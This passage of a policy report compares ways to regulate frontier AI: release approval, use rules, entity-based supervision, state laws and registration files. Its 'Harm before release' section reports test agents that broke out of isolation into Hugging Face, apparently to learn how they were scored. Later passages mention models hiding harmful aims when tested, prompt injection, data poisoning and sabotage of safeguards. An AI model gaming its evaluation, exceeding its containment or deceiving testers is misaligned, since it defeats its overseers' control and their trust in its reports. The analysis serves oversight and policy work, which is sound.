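Carpenter and Ezell do not conclude that approval is impossible. The FDA gained its powers over decades. A 1906 law let the government remove bad drugs from the market, review before sale began in the 1930s, and companies did not have to prove that their drugs worked until 1962. AI regulators could also start with reporting duties and learn which tests are informative. But Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that a catastrophe could happen while the regulator is still learning.

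### The United States in the summer of 2026

The US government began considering release approval after Anthropic announced in April 2026 that a Mythos model had powerful hacking abilities. An early draft of an executive order would have given the government access to new models 90 days before release. Lawfare reported that the White House cancelled a signing ceremony after technology leaders objected, some of whom feared that a voluntary review could become a licensing requirement. Twelve days later, President Trump signed a version with a shorter access period.

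The White House's order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, provides for a secret test of AI models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", whom the government helps to select. Under section 3(c), this part of the order does not authorise compulsory licensing. Just Security argued that the president could not lawfully have imposed licensing without a new law or an existing power that the order does not cite.

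On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company had no reliable way to sort users by nationality, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone.

The government had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both sides, reportedly Amazon, had shown how to use Fable as a cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the jailbreak revealed only a few minor software flaws, which were already known and which other public models could also find. It adds that no developer can yet prevent every jailbreak, so the same standard would stop nearly all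 new releases. Outsiders had little basis for choosing between these accounts, because the government had published neither its evidence nor a standard for judging it.

On 26 June the department let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", as Fortune (2026) reported, and more than 100 American companies and federal agencies regained access. The government lifted the restrictions on Fable 5 a few days later, and the model was back online on 1 July. Anthropic agreed to let federal officials test future models before release and to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks.

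Meanwhile, two White House offices asked OpenAI to launch GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved customers first. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the government had never before asked an American company to restrict a model ahead of its launch. The preview began on 26 June with around 20 companies. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) calls the arrangement a short-term step that should not become the default, because it keeps the best tools from cyber defenders and others. The White House cleared a broad release after further testing, and Holmberg's *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (2026) reported that it was due on 9 July.

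The three steps acted on different things:

| Date | Step | Regulated object | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Executive order | The release of models with strong hacking abilities | Voluntary |
| 12 June | Letter to Anthropic | Foreign nationals' access to two named models | Licence requirement under export law |
| 26 June | GPT-5.6 preview | The choice of first customers for one model | Government request |

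### Is using a model an export?

The letter to Anthropic had the most force but the least certain legal basis. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes three things export law might control: the weights, dangerous outputs, and any access to the running model. Weights fit export law best, but they stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer uses the model. A control on weights alone would mainly have affected the company's foreign staff, including some of the researchers who might have fixed the problem. Outputs could count as controlled technology if they helped someone carry out a cyberattack, but that would not obviously justify banning every other use of the model.

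The government chose to control access, but the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that export law extends that far. A foreign national in the United States receives an export only if someone "releases" technology to them, and a person who sends Fable a question sees the reply but not the weights or code. Even the AI Diffusion Rule did not restrict such use. The government could answer that customers can extract a model's abilities by distillation. But the essay notes that the same regulations do not treat giving a foreigner a finished program as a release, even though a skilled person can sometimes work out the source code from it.

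Congress could settle the question. In January the House passed a bill that would extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members doubted existing law was enough.

### Critics and defenders

Many of the critics accept that a government should be able to stop a dangerous release. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that licensing may be necessary, but that this was its worst form because the government acted after launch and without agreed thresholds. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. Its main objection is the risk of favouritism, because under secret rules an administration could give one political party early access to a powerful model before an election and refuse it to the other.

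The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, opposes an FDA for AI but considers the informal system worse in some ways. A formal agency has to give reasons and allow appeals, whereas Anthropic had to negotiate in private. The company was in a separate dispute with the Defense Department at the time, which made it harder to tell a safety decision from a punishment.

Defenders can point out that the government received a warning about a model already in public use and had no better tool among its ordinary powers. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had spent the following weeks working with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable.

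The remark, quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, suggests that officials did see themselves as deciding whether the model could return. Anthropic also wants the government to be able to block unsafe deployments, as long as Congress creates that power and the process is fair and based on technical facts.

De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, proposes making the rules public while keeping the tests secret. Export controls have long used public thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, while officials' assessment methods stayed classified. The government could similarly publish the kinds of hacking ability that would lead to a review of an AI model. De Mooy would also set a time limit on the review, after which the developer could release the model unless the government invoked a specific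 legal power and explained why.

The White House finished its framework in August but had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared in September. The framework's coverage also depends on which companies join. In June, the White House was still urging Meta to submit its models, according to Hale's *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (2026).

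The summer's events show that a government can get a closed model off the market within hours. They are weak evidence that review makes releases safer, because nobody outside the process knows what the tests found or whether the delays prevented an attack.

### Approving particular uses

The best argument for use approval is that the same model can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another. A model's mistake could kill someone if it is diagnosing a patient, but matters little if it is writing a poem. A rule on uses can impose strict conditions on medical diagnosis and none on poetry, and health regulators already know what a safe diagnosis requires.

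The EU AI Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including hiring, education, credit, policing and border control. A company that supplies a system for one of these uses must manage the system's risks, document how it works and make human oversight possible. In most of these areas the supplier checks its own compliance, so the process is closer to registration under REACH than to approval by the FDA.

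These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but Cooley notes that an amending regulation came into force on 27 July. They now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products such as machinery. Nobody can measure how well the duties work until they begin. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that lawmakers delayed them so that companies would have technical standards and guidance first. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, objects that the rules are still too demanding and that the EU has only gained time.

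The list also leaves out the most serious misuse, such as terrorists designing weapons, because the people who plan it will not ask for permission. The act covers these dangers in its separate rules on general-purpose models.

China's 2023 measures on generative AI require a security assessment and a filing for services that could influence public opinion. The James Madison Institute, an American think tank, argues that registration has turned into licensing, and that the government can now veto which AI products people use and what those products say. It fears that American reviews could develop the same way, because a government that controls a company's access to the market can demand other concessions. Much of the Chinese review concerns political content, so it is poor evidence of whether such reviews make AI safer.

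### Texas HB 1709

Rules on use can also burden far more people than intended. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of HB 1709, a bill that Texas legislators considered until March 2025. It was meant to prevent discrimination by AI systems, and it covered the companies that used them as well as developers and distributors. It exempted small businesses as users, but everyone else it covered would have had to write risk plans and impact assessments for any AI decision that could materially affect a person's access to things like jobs, loans or health care.

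The problem was that the word "decision" could include small choices leading to a larger one. Suppose a large retailer advertises a job on social media. The site's algorithm decides who sees the ad, so the retailer might need an impact assessment just to post it. The retailer might need another if a manager used a chatbot to draft the job description, and would also have to answer technical questions about the chatbot that even AI researchers might find hard.

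Ball and Ramakrishnan expect such rules to slow the spread of AI, because companies would leave every decision about it to senior managers instead of letting staff experiment. They report that legislators in at least a dozen states proposed bills with the same basic framework. A narrower definition would have avoided HB 1709's oddest results, so the bill is better evidence against vague use rules than against use rules in general. A more basic objection is that users cannot detect a tendency to deceive that a model acquired in training, so it makes little sense to put the duty on them if the system might defraud them.

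### Driverless cars in California

California's permits for driverless cars avoid most of these problems. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and putting driverless cars into public service. Each permit covers particular roads and conditions. A company that wants to carry paying passengers also needs permission from the Public Utilities Commission.

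Regulating deployments lets a state withdraw part of a permission. In October 2023 California suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, but Cruise could still test with safety drivers. On 11 November 2026 the state barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Fortune reported that month that several had entered a construction closure and that one had tried to get round highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo, which said nobody was hurt, paused its driverless freeway rides nationwide but kept running on city streets, where it gives more than half a million rides a week.

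The permits did not prevent the freeway incident, but they let the state respond proportionately. By contrast, an order about foreign users of Fable shut out all users.

Driverless taxis are unusually easy to regulate this way. Few companies run them, and police can see whether one is on a freeway. Regulators also have a good measure of harm. Waymo's own analysis found that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles, and outsiders can check this against crash reports. No similar figure exists for a general-purpose model, which people use for thousands of purposes that can fail in different ways.

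### Harm before release

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of a large group of AI agents that were supposed to be isolated. Hundreds of them broke into Hugging Face. METR investigated and found in August that the agents' actions seemed aimed mainly at learning how the test was scored. OpenAI was running the agents itself, and no customer had misused them.

Release approval would not have covered the test, because OpenAI was not releasing anything. Use approval would probably not have covered it either, since lists of high-risk uses concern services such as hiring and credit. Requiring approval could increase this kind of risk, because developers would run more tests of dangerous abilities to satisfy the regulator. A law that requires such tests therefore also needs rules for containing the models during testing.

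The EU AI Act is unclear about internal deployment. Its recitals exclude some models that a company uses purely for internal processes, but never models with systemic risk. Article 2, however, exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. A developer could argue that this exemption covers an internal evaluation, at least if the model is new. China's 2023 measures do not apply to organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the Chinese public.

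In the United States, the June order lets developers consult the government about models still under development, but its 30-day window is tied to release. The letter to Anthropic did affect internal use, though only by foreign employees. California's S.B. 53 goes further by requiring large developers to say in their safety frameworks how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, and to send the state regular summaries of their assessments. They do not need the state's permission for that use. California can also sue after an incident, as it did in November over the break-in, alleging that OpenAI's safeguards were inadequate.

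A broader rule on use could cover some internal deployment. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a developer that uses its own model to trade on financial markets. A rule on AI trading would apply to that developer just as it would to a bank. But legislators would have to specify the use in advance, and they are unlikely to foresee everything a developer might do with an unreleased model.

### Ways around a deployment rule

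The most obvious way for a developer to avoid release approval is to keep its best model in-house. It could still sell the software the model writes or the drugs the model discovers. The public would get some of the benefit, but the regulator would never examine the model.

If a law counted only general availability as a release, a developer could also call its launch a preview and serve thousands of customers for months without approval. The June order partly addresses this by setting its window before the release to trusted partners. But De Mooy points out that GPT-5.6's preview left it unclear when the 30 days begin and what happens when they end.

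Companies can also evade rules on use, because these rules depend on a system's stated purpose. A company might sell a "document summariser" that employers then use to rank job applicants. Under the EU act, a business that repurposes someone else's system for a high-risk use takes on the supplier's duties, as Mills (2026) explains in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*. This formally closes the loophole, but it puts the duties on a company that may know little about the model. Carpenter and Ezell warn that deployers often have less expertise than developers and cannot see the confidential information they would need to test a system thoroughly.

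Users may ignore the terms, as some farmers did with dicamba. A developer that hosts its own model can at least watch for this. OpenAI's software can pause a suspicious answer while a larger model reviews the conversation, and can look for patterns across an account. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, although it admits that this hurts its relations with customers.

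Combinations of models are even harder to regulate. A company can connect several approved models so that they share information, use tools and give each other tasks. De Mooy argues that reviews of individual models miss the resulting risks, and that whoever assembles the system should also be accountable for it.

### Supervising developers and deployers

Release approval needs few inspectors because there are so few frontier developers, but the inspectors need rare skills. Carpenter and Ezell note that most of the expense comes from the tests that companies run beforehand rather than from the agency's decision. Delay is another drawback. Fable was unavailable for 19 days, and businesses that relied on it had no warning.

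Requiring approval for uses of AI spreads the compliance work across the economy. The European Commission has estimated that compliance costs an extra €23,850 to €40,400 per system for certain high-risk systems (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*). A large bank could easily afford this, but a small recruitment agency might give up its system instead.

Regulating deployments also requires people to check the deployers. Carpenter and Ezell cite official figures showing that American government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and no comparable workforce exists for AI. Existing regulators could take on some of the work, since they already inspect hospitals, banks and airlines. But they would need the developer's help to understand the model, and a dozen of them might review the same general-purpose model at once. If each ran its own safety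 tests, the developer would have to answer the same questions repeatedly. A shared review of the base model, like the EU's review of a pesticide's active substance, would avoid this.

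## Should the law regulate the developer instead?

The same company usually devises the algorithms, runs the training, stores the weights and is the first to deploy the model. A legislature could therefore regulate the company instead of choosing one of these four. Ball and Ramakrishnan call this entity-based regulation. They want lawmakers to rely on it more than on rules about models or uses, though they would keep some rules of both kinds.

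### Spending as the trigger

The sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Only work on broadly capable models counts, so a bank's spending on fraud-detection software would not. The figure is illustrative, and legislators could choose another, count only spending on compute, or add a test based on training compute.

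Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer this trigger to one based on a model's compute, partly because frontier companies change more slowly than their models and legislators without technical training can keep track of the companies. They also worry that a trigger based on a model's dangerous abilities would give developers a reason not to look for such abilities, since finding one would bring them under the law.

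They leave open which duties the law should impose on developers. Light regulation might only require companies to publish facts about their safety tests, while heavy regulation might resemble the constant inspection of nuclear power plants. In between, a company might have to appoint a chief risk officer who reports directly to the board.

Regulating the company also makes it less important to decide when an altered model becomes a new one. A developer could report regularly on any major new capability or dangerous tendency it had found in anything it was training, storing or deploying. Between reports, it would disclose any major decision likely to bring a large gain in capability or a serious added risk, whether it called the result a new model or an update. Someone would still have to judge which gains are large, and Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that this is hard.

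### Banks and drugs

Ball and Ramakrishnan draw on US law when they compare frontier AI with banks rather than drugs. US law mostly regulates drugs one product at a time, but it regulates many financial companies as institutions, with rules that vary by company size. Drug development is also slow and changes little from year to year, unlike frontier AI development.

Like a bank, the developer of a widely used AI system provides a continuing service that can fail at any time. An attacker might hide instructions on a web page to trick AI agents into revealing private data, or plant malicious text in the training data so that the model fails later. Either attack could disrupt businesses across the economy, even if the model could not cause a catastrophe by itself. Faults can also spread between the developer's own systems. If the developer uses a model with hidden harmful aims to train the next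 model or to watch for intruders, every system that depends on that work is suspect.

The comparison works best for closed models. Published weights are more like a drug that has left the factory, because better management at the developer can't change the copies people already have. Bank supervision also doesn't guarantee safety, as the 2008 financial crisis showed.

### Risks outside any one model

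Besides the theft of a training method, Ball and Ramakrishnan list several risks that rules about models would miss. A badly vetted employee could sabotage the company's safety systems, or managers could quietly remove the internal checks meant to prevent such sabotage.

Models can also be more dangerous together than apart. Suppose a developer's best model is a highly capable agent with no secret knowledge of biological weapons, and a much weaker model has some. Each might pass its safety test, but someone who connected them could have both the knowledge and the ability to act on it. A system of several hundred small models might also be as dangerous as one large model, even if each took too little compute to fall under the law.

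When a developer uses its own model internally to trade, the risk also depends partly on the developer's strategy, staff and other software. The attack on Hugging Face likewise depended on how well OpenAI had isolated its agents. A legal duty on the company could have applied before any release.

These examples show that some risks need rules about conduct, but not which rules would work. Ball and Ramakrishnan themselves say it is not obvious how, "if at all", the law should regulate things like staff vetting and the handling of secrets.

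### Three state laws

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (S.B. 315) all combine a test of the model's training compute with a test of the company's revenue. A "frontier developer" is one that trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It becomes a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

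All frontier developers must publish a short report when they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model, covering matters such as its intended uses and any restrictions. They must also report critical safety incidents. Large developers must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which the laws define as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The framework must cover the security of unreleased weights, internal use and the company's own governance. Large developers must also send summaries of their assessments of internal use to the state, normally every three months.

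Some of these duties attach to the company and others to each deployment. The laws differ mainly in these details:

| | California S.B. 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois S.B. 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Company registration | None | Renewed every two years | Renewed every year |
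| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

Carahsoft's *Illinois SB 315*, a technology vendor's summary, is the source for the Illinois penalties and adds that only the attorney general can enforce them. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes Illinois as the first state to require independent audits of these developers.

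New York registers the developer rather than the model. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a statement of its names, addresses, main owners and contacts. If it fails to file, the state can charge it $1,000 a day. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported in November that registration had opened and the attorney general had set up a team to enforce the law.

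None of the three laws sets a safety standard that models must meet. The developer writes its own framework, and the state can penalise it for breaking its own rules. To loosen those rules, the developer only has to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It also explains in the framework how it decides when a model has changed enough to need a new report. Illinois's auditors will check whether the developer has met these requirements, so one with a weak framework could still get a good audit.

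The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis prepared for the State Assembly, shows that late amendments weakened the bill. They removed independent audits that would have started in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. The new maximum penalty is only 0.2% of that threshold. In California and New York, the main civil penalties apply only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that conceals an incident breaks the law but does not face them.

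All three laws also define incidents narrowly. The theft of a frontier model's weights is a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury, or to harm on the scale of a catastrophe. A foreign government could therefore steal a developer's best model without the developer having to report it. The Hugging Face attack injured nobody, so OpenAI would probably have had to report it only if the agents had deceived the company to get around its controls, in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk.

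The compute test creates another gap. Kaplan's figures imply that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 were not "frontier models" under these laws. Even if a larger model made Anthropic a frontier developer, the company would not have had to publish the required reports for those models. A spending test would have covered the whole company, and the law could have applied the duties to all its models. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year from 2027, but the legislature would have to pass them.

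### Small companies with dangerous models

Three trade groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, argued that S.B. 53 should focus on "model risk, not developer size". They pointed to DeepSeek as a small company with a powerful model. They quoted the state's expert group, which had warned that thresholds based on a developer's characteristics could miss such companies while including huge firms in other industries that were only trying out AI.

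Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger deals with the second problem, because it counts only spending on frontier AI. It would also cover a start-up that had raised billions of dollars but had no revenue, and that could therefore avoid most of the duties in the three state laws. But it would miss a company that trained a dangerous model for $200 million. The state laws would at least require that company to publish a report and disclose incidents if the training used more than 10^26 operations.

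Ball and Ramakrishnan take this objection seriously but reply that the most advanced developers will still pose distinctive risks, such as sophisticated deception by their models, even if dangerous abilities spread to many others. If only a few smaller companies had models with these abilities, a second law could cover them. If many did, governments might consider strict limits on possessing powerful models, but Ball and Ramakrishnan worry about the effect on personal liberty and doubt that such limits would work without close international cooperation. They would also invest heavily in protecting critical infrastructure. They admit they have no very good answer to how to regulate models behind the frontier. California's lawmakers likewise acknowledged in S.B. 53 that smaller companies may pose catastrophic risks in future and that the state may then need another law.

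### Spin-offs and affiliates

A developer could divide its research among several companies so that none spends $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already have ways to deal with this. Courts can "pierce the corporate veil", meaning they look past a company to its owners, and banking rules can treat companies under common control together. An artificial split would also be easy to notice because so few companies work at the frontier.

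The state laws already add up the revenue of companies under common control. If a parent company earns $5 billion and its AI subsidiary earns $40 million, the subsidiary meets the revenue threshold. *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*, by the law firm Steptoe, warns that a start-up's affiliates could include its major investors. The state approach is stricter than REACH, under which each subsidiary counts only its own tonnes of a substance and the duties concern that substance, not the company's conduct as a whole.

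California's compute test may still leave a gap. Suppose one company trains a model with 0.8 × 10^26 operations and its sister company adds another 0.4 × 10^26. The total is above the threshold, but each company could argue that it is not a frontier developer because the test in S.B. 53 depends on how much compute the "person" used. New York and Illinois define a person to include a group "acting in concert", which should close this gap in their laws.

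A genuine spin-off, in which researchers leave to found an independent company, is harder to cover because the company starts with no revenue. Even if it earns $2 billion in its first year, it does not become a large developer under the state laws until the following year. Ball and Ramakrishnan's test would apply sooner because it includes planned spending, but it would still not cover a company that needed only $300 million to train a frontier model.

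### Foreign developers and published models

Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* explains that the three state laws cover any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states, wherever the company is based. The laws are harder to enforce against foreign developers. A foreign developer with American customers may comply to keep them, but one that publishes its weights and has no assets in the United States can ignore a fine. State officials also have no authority to inspect its offices abroad. The main text of Ball and Ramakrishnan's paper contains no answer to this problem.

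An AI law could place duties on the American cloud companies that host foreign models, just as REACH normally makes importers responsible for foreign chemicals. The law would then regulate deployment as well as developers, and it would not cover people who run the model files on their own computers.

A published model may outlast its developer. Under the state laws, publishing weights counts as deployment, so the developer must report on the model when it publishes them. If the company later closes, nobody is left to update the framework, report incidents or pay penalties. Someone who downloads the model and fine-tunes it lightly does not take on these duties in California or New York, because they have not used more than 10^26 operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't address this problem in their main text either, beyond supporting stronger defences in general. Regulating the developer can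 reduce the risk before it publishes a model, but has little effect on copies that remain after the developer closes.

### Evaluators inside the companies

To supervise a company's conduct, someone has to see how it works from the inside. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

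OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

These arrangements come closer to Ball and Ramakrishnan's idea than the state laws do, because outsiders can study a company's monitoring and internal use directly. But unlike bank examiners, who have legal powers, these evaluators depend on agreements with the companies they examine, so a developer with something serious to hide could decline to invite them.

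Redactions also limit what the public can learn. In October 2026 METR reviewed part of Anthropic's risk report and agreed, as its best guess, that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low. But examples withheld from the public led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers could not check those examples, but a regulator with access to the unredacted reports could.

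Illinois's audits will provide part of this access by law from 2028. Auditors may see unredacted documents, and neither they nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer can pay the auditors but cannot make payment depend on the result. It can require auditors to read documents on its premises and restrict their note-taking. It must publish a redacted version of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

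Another option is a self-regulatory organisation, an industry body whose rules bind its members by law. Lawfare reports that the executive branch is considering one for AI. All frontier developers would have to follow its rules, but they could appeal to its supervising government agency and then to a federal court. Critics fear that the industry would control such a body or that its rules would be stifling. The proposal would address these concerns through careful governance design, so the body's value would depend on details that officials have yet to settle.

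### The cost of supervising a few companies

California's official estimates suggest that receiving and reading reports is cheap. The Assembly analysis puts the emergency office's continuing costs in the low millions of dollars a year. The Department of Technology might need hundreds of thousands more to review the definitions, and the Department of Justice at least the low hundreds of thousands if it hires staff for enforcement. The total is probably a few million dollars a year, excluding any major lawsuit. It is low because S.B. 53 does not require officials to inspect developers or test their models.

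Inspection would cost more. If ten developers each had six resident examiners, as Anthropic has from METR, the regulator would need 60 examiners. At ECHA's 2025 cost of about €200,000 for each member of its evaluation staff, they would cost about €12 million a year. Even if the expense of AI specialists, managers, lawyers and secure computers tripled that to €36 million, each developer would owe €3.6 million, well under 1% of the $1 billion in research spending that would bring it under the law.

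New York plans to recover its costs by charging each large developer a share. Finding enough qualified people may be harder than paying for them, especially if several states want their own. States could at least avoid collecting the same information separately. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that they share confidential safety reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already use.

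## What would a registration file for a frontier model contain?

Frontier AI developers already write much of what a registration file like a chemical dossier would need, but they spread it across safety frameworks, model reports and risk reports that use different definitions. The file would put this material in a fixed order, so that a regulator could compare models and notice what was missing.

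### Two earlier proposals

Leigh Dodds's *Can the regulation of hazardous substances help us think about regulation of AI?* (2020) drew on REACH and American pesticide law to suggest that companies register AI systems built for well-defined purposes, such as facial recognition or self-driving cars. Companies would submit standard documentation and test their systems using agreed protocols. They would share data and costs, as chemical companies do, and after some years other firms might be free to reuse the trained models.

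Dodds called this a thought experiment and acknowledged that there may be few AI applications whose data needs are similar enough for sharing to help. Another problem is that general-purpose models, unlike facial recognition systems, have no single error rate for testers to measure.

In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) starts from general-purpose models and asks companies for less. In July 2023, Hadfield, Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly proposed a national registry for models just beyond GPT-4, which was then the largest available. They chose that threshold because governments knew little about such models, not because they had found that danger began there.

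A developer would disclose the model's size, its training compute, the amount and sources of its training data, the tests it had run, and what it knew about the model's abilities and risks. The developer would not have to run any particular test or meet any standard. Only the government would see the disclosures, and it could penalise developers for fraud or omissions.

Commercial buyers would also have to check that a model was registered, just as employers check that a new recruit may legally work. This would put pressure on foreign developers to register, and the government could stop sales quickly by suspending a registration. Buyers' software might need to check the registry each time it sent the model a request. But suspension would do little to stop a developer from using its own model, and Hadfield leaves open whether a business should have to check an open-weight model that it runs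 for itself.

Requiring disclosure alone imposes little burden, but the regulator learns only what the developer chose to test. A "no data, no market" rule avoids this problem if regulators know which tests to demand. For frontier AI they only partly know, so a registration file would have to include the results of required tests, where usable tests exist, and everything else the developer knows about the model.

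### Identity and descent

The file would begin with the model's name and version, a digital fingerprint of its weights, its training compute and data, and the company responsible for it. A derived model's file would also list its parents, meaning any model whose weights it started from or whose outputs made up a substantial part of its training data.

The existing document closest to a registration file is the model report under the EU's code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI Ireland Limited is responsible for the company's EU duties and OpenAI OpCo LLC for its Californian ones, so the same model could have a different registrant in each place. In drug law, as Carpenter and Ezell explain, the company that submits the dossier, called the "sponsor",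 is responsible even if another company discovered the drug. An AI law could make whoever puts a derived model into use responsible for its file.

No agreed test shows when a changed model has become a new one, so an AI law could borrow the idea of REACH's substance identity profiles. A developer might state in advance that it could add up to 1% more training compute, as long as no required test score moved by more than a set margin. It would record changes within those limits in the existing file and submit a new file for larger ones. The limit on scores is meant to catch fine-tuning that uses little compute but has large effects.

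### Tests that grow with the risk

REACH asks for more data as tonnage rises. An AI law could use training compute to decide which models need a file and then use test results to decide how much the file must contain. For example:

| Risk band | What puts a model in it | What the file must add |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | The law covers the model | Results of standard screening tests, all other tests run, and known risks |
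| Raised | Screening shows expert-level skill in a dangerous field | Tests by outside evaluators, with the safeguards on and off |
| Severe | The developer cannot rule out that the model would help cause mass harm | A full argument that the safeguards work, and tests by the regulator |

A model could be in different bands for different dangers. OpenAI already rates its models this way. In November EconoTimes reported that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol were both in OpenAI's "Critical" tier for cybersecurity, but only Astra had reached the "High" tier for AI self-improvement.

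Developers' published safety frameworks are the closest existing documents to a registration file, but a regulator could not simply adopt their definitions. OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to explain how its practices fit EU and Californian law, and kept its older Preparedness Framework for its own decisions. According to the new framework, the older one may define catastrophic risk differently and does not depend on legal compute thresholds. If even one company uses two sets of definitions, the law would have to set its own before anyone could compare files.

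Toxicologists agree on how to run a 28-day study in rodents, but AI evaluators, despite having many tests, have no agreed way to find the upper limit of a model's abilities. In June METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, could not establish a limit from the results, and concluded that it would need to develop more hard tasks. For Mythos 5.1 in September, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and a staff interview. It also had ten business days to run a few tests of its own. A regulator could receive hundreds of scores and still not know how much more the model could do.

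Evaluators also have no agreed test for harmful aims that a model conceals, because a model may behave well when it detects that it is being tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among its limitations that models may be aware of being tested more often than the company believes.

A developer could also leave an unfavourable test out of the file. Drug companies find this harder, because any drug under study in the United States must be registered with the FDA. AI developers could similarly log each required test before starting it, and the regulator could then ask about any missing results.

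### Uses, safeguards and known gaps

No developer could list everything people do with a chatbot the way a pesticide label can list every approved crop, so the file would describe who can use the model, which tools it can operate, how much inference compute it can use and which requests the developer blocks. California, New York and Illinois already require deployment reports that cover intended uses and restrictions.

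Internal use needs its own entry. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is a useful precedent because it assessed the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with their participation. But there is no standard measure of how exposed a company is to its own agents. A regulator might begin by counting the hours agents spend with access to important systems. This would be a crude proxy for exposure but easy to count, like tonnage in chemical law.

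The section on safeguards would resemble a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. The aviation and nuclear power industries already use safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. But it describes full safety cases as an aspiration, because each new level of AI capability adds complexity that is hard to predict.

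Anthropic's August 2026 report is one of the closest existing examples. It grew out of *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which the company wrote as practice for possible future obligations. The August report divides its argument about misalignment into claims, such as that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. A regulator can challenge each claim separately, which is much easier than challenging a general assurance that a model is safe.

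The file would also list the developer's known gaps, such as missing tests, weak safeguards and uncertain assumptions. Anthropic already publishes a section on limitations, but a developer can report only the gaps it has found. A security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report: Reading It For The Cybers* (2026), notes that the company disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier, a filter that detects dangerous content. The discovery led Anthropic to raise its estimate of one chemical and biological risk. Any file it had submitted during those months could honestly have described the safeguard as working.

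### Events that require an update

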